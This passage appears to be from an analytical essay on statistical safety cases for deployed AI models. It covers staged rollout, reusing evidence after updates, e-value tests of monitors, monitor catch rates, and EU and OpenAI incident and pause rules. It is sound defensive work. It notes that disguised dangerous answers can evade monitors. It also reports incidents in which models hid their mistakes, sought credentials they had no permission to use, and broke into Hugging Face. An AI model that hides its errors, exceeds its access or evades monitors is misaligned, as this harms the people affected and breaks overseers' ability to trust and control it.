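These calculations assume that the failure rate and the mix of demands stay the same, that failures are roughly independent, and that no failure has happened yet. Bishop and colleagues think these assumptions suit simple vehicles in controlled places, such as mines, but would hold for cars on public roads only for short periods between upgrades.

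Bishop and colleagues also don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a complex machine-learned system is free of faults, so for early road tests they substitute a belief that the failure rate is very low. In their example, a developer is 80% sure that a car causes no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the test fleet will have no accidents. This gives a k of 3. The developer can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If there are no accidents, those 13 car-months support another 39, which is 4.3 months of driving for nine cars. The approximation works only while the fleet's total distance is small compared with 100 million kilometres.

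A staged release limits the damage when the operator can stop after the first failure. If a test car crashes, for example, the developer can halt the trial. But even in a small pilot, one answer with working pathogen instructions could cause the catastrophe that the limit was meant to prevent.

A small pilot is also unlikely to reveal flaws that matter at full scale. A flaw with a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ has a 96% chance of causing no catastrophes in a year at a million queries a day, but would cause about 36 a year at a billion. The operator could learn more from near misses, such as answers that contain part of a dangerous procedure, because they are more common than catastrophes. But the operator would need evidence of how the two are related, since a model might rarely give partial instructions and still fail completely when somebody finds the right trick.

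An operator who updates the model every month never has more than a month's record for the current version. Bishop and colleagues would count the old record in full if the developer could show convincingly that the changes had not reduced safety. They also warn that repairs to a machine-learned system may only make its failure rate fluctuate, with no lasting improvement.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much partial credit to give an old record. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven safely through winter in one city and is about to drive there in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the analyst is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. The car's 1,000 clean winter scenarios are then worth about 120 clean summer ones. Adding them to 200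 clean summer scenarios raises confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios from 84.4% to 89.9%. More winter driving would help very little, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

At that exchange rate, a clean year with the assistant's old version would count as about six weeks with the new one. The true rate could be much worse, because the car's software stayed the same in the example, while a model update changes the system itself. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

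### Looking at the results more than once

An operator with live traffic will check the results every day, and each check is another chance for random variation to produce a misleading result. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that traditional confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance.

An operator uses a monitor to scan the assistant's answers for dangerous content, and plants harmful answers in the traffic to test it. The operator wants 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of harmful answers. In one standard test, the monitor passes if it catches all of 29 planted answers. Other standard tests allow one miss in 46, two in 61, three in 76 or four in 89. If the operator picks one of these tests beforehand, a monitor that misses exactly 10% has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the operator starts with 29 answers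 and extends the test whenever the monitor falls short, that chance grows to 11% by the 89th answer. With unlimited extensions, such a monitor is certain to pass eventually.

A confidence sequence avoids this error. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, such that every interval contains the true value with a joint probability of at least 1 − δ. The operator can therefore check the interval after every observation and stop at any time.

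E-values can provide such a guarantee. They work like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the statement that the monitor misses 10% or more. Each catch multiplies the money by 1.1, and each miss multiplies it by 0.1. If the monitor misses exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. If it misses more, the gambler loses on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20. The operator can therefore stop as soon as the total reaches $20 and have 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 10%.

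A test that lets the operator check the results at any time requires 32 catches in a row, compared with 29 for the standard test. With one miss, it requires 57 planted answers in all, compared with 46.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses betting to set an upper limit on the probability that an AI system will fail in a way testers have not yet seen. Testers run one input at a time, record any new kind of failure, update the limit, and stop when it is low enough. In the simplest version, the inputs must be independent draws from the traffic the system will face. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses related methods to check each month whether a lender's deployed risk model is still accurate.

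The operator can recalculate the limit of 3/n as clean tests accumulate without weakening its 95% confidence, provided that no failure has occurred. If the true failure rate is p, the limit becomes false only when n passes 3/p, and there is only a 5% chance of seeing no failures by then. This confidence no longer holds across versions if the operator finds a failure, patches the model and restarts the count. Each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so five in a row have a 23% chance of producing at least one pass. An operator who wants no more than 0.5% total doubt across ten versions has to allow each one 0.05%, which takes 43% more clean tests per version than allowing each one 0.5%.

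### Monitors that miss failures

After release, the operator learns about most dangerous answers from its monitor, so it sees alarms rather than failures. If the monitor catches each failure with probability c, a query produces a genuine alarm with probability cp. The chance of no alarms in n queries is then about e^(−ncp). Setting this equal to δ gives:

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/(cn)

At 95% confidence, a catch rate of 90% gives a limit of 3.3/n, the same as for a grader that misses a tenth of failures. Incomplete coverage raises the limit further. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. If a monitor scanned a random 80% of the assistant's traffic, the overall catch rate would be 72% and the limit 4.2/n. If human reviewers also dismissed one genuine alarm in ten,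 the limit would be 4.6/n.

The catch rate is itself an estimate. To keep the total doubt at 5%, the operator could allow 2.5% for the catch rate and 2.5% for the failure rate. The monitor would then have to catch 36 of 36 planted failures to support a catch rate of at least 90%, and a deployment record with no flagged failures would support a limit of 4.1/n on the failure rate.

These corrections are small because they assume that the monitor misses failures at random. Suppose that nine in ten dangerous answers are crude and the monitor catches 99% of them, while the rest are skilfully disguised and it catches only 9% of those. The average catch rate is still 90%, but the limit for disguised answers is 33/n. After a year with no alarms, the operator couldn't rule out 33 disguised answers, ten times the number calculated from the average rate. These may also be the most dangerous answers,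 since someone who can disguise a request is more likely to be able to use the answer.

The operator should therefore use the catch rate for the worst failures, not the average. Tests with planted failures may overstate that rate, because testers can disguise failures only in ways they know. Outsiders may think of other disguises. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

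### Duties to report, pause and reassess

Developers and regulators in late 2026 mostly require a new assessment when a model changes or something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, commits the company to updating its report on a model if something has "materially undermined" the reasons for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities have not materially changed.

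A model's traffic could therefore grow a thousandfold and the model could still pass the six-month check without a new report. OpenAI might count the growth as a use that increases risk, but the framework sets no traffic volume at which it must do so. OpenAI does document foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold", and traffic could be one of them.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to complete a full risk assessment before releasing one of the most capable models and before any significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that developers must file a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and then follow up until they have resolved it. The Code is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting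 under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act.

Article 73 of the Act sets separate deadlines for reporting incidents with high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The law firm Freshfields lists them as 15 days in general, ten after a death, and two after a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hinder later investigation. This rule is sensible because a hasty patch can destroy evidence of what went wrong. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system, but a report made after one of the assistant's worst failures comes too late to prevent the harm from that failure.

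OpenAI has begun to disclose some near misses voluntarily. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days, cases that need a minor investigation within 12, and complex cases later. The first six included models that hid their mistakes and models that looked for credentials they had no permission to use. The earliest had happened about 11 months earlier. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the industry still had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

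After models under evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI also tightened its rules for pausing training runs and evaluations. Under the new rules, its monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune (2026). If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that research jobs have a mechanism to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

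These rules cover research and training, but they show why a deadline set in minutes gives less protection as traffic grows. At a million queries a day, the assistant would answer about 42,000 in the hour allowed for an alert and a decision. At a billion a day, it would answer about 42 million in that hour and about 400,000 more in the 35 seconds after the order.

The closest thing to a rule about scale is in the AI Act's criteria for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, which are listed in an annex. They include a model's autonomy and use of tools, which the European Commission says can be decisive. They also include the number of users, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. The criteria help determine whether a model falls under the stricter rules, but they don't require a new assessment when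 the number of users later grows from 10,000 to ten million.

None of these rules sets a volume of traffic that would require revising a safety case. The assistant's operator could set one by stating how many queries a year its case covers. A case written for a million queries a day would cover 365 million a year, and the operator would have to revise it before its forecast exceeded that number, even if the model had not changed.
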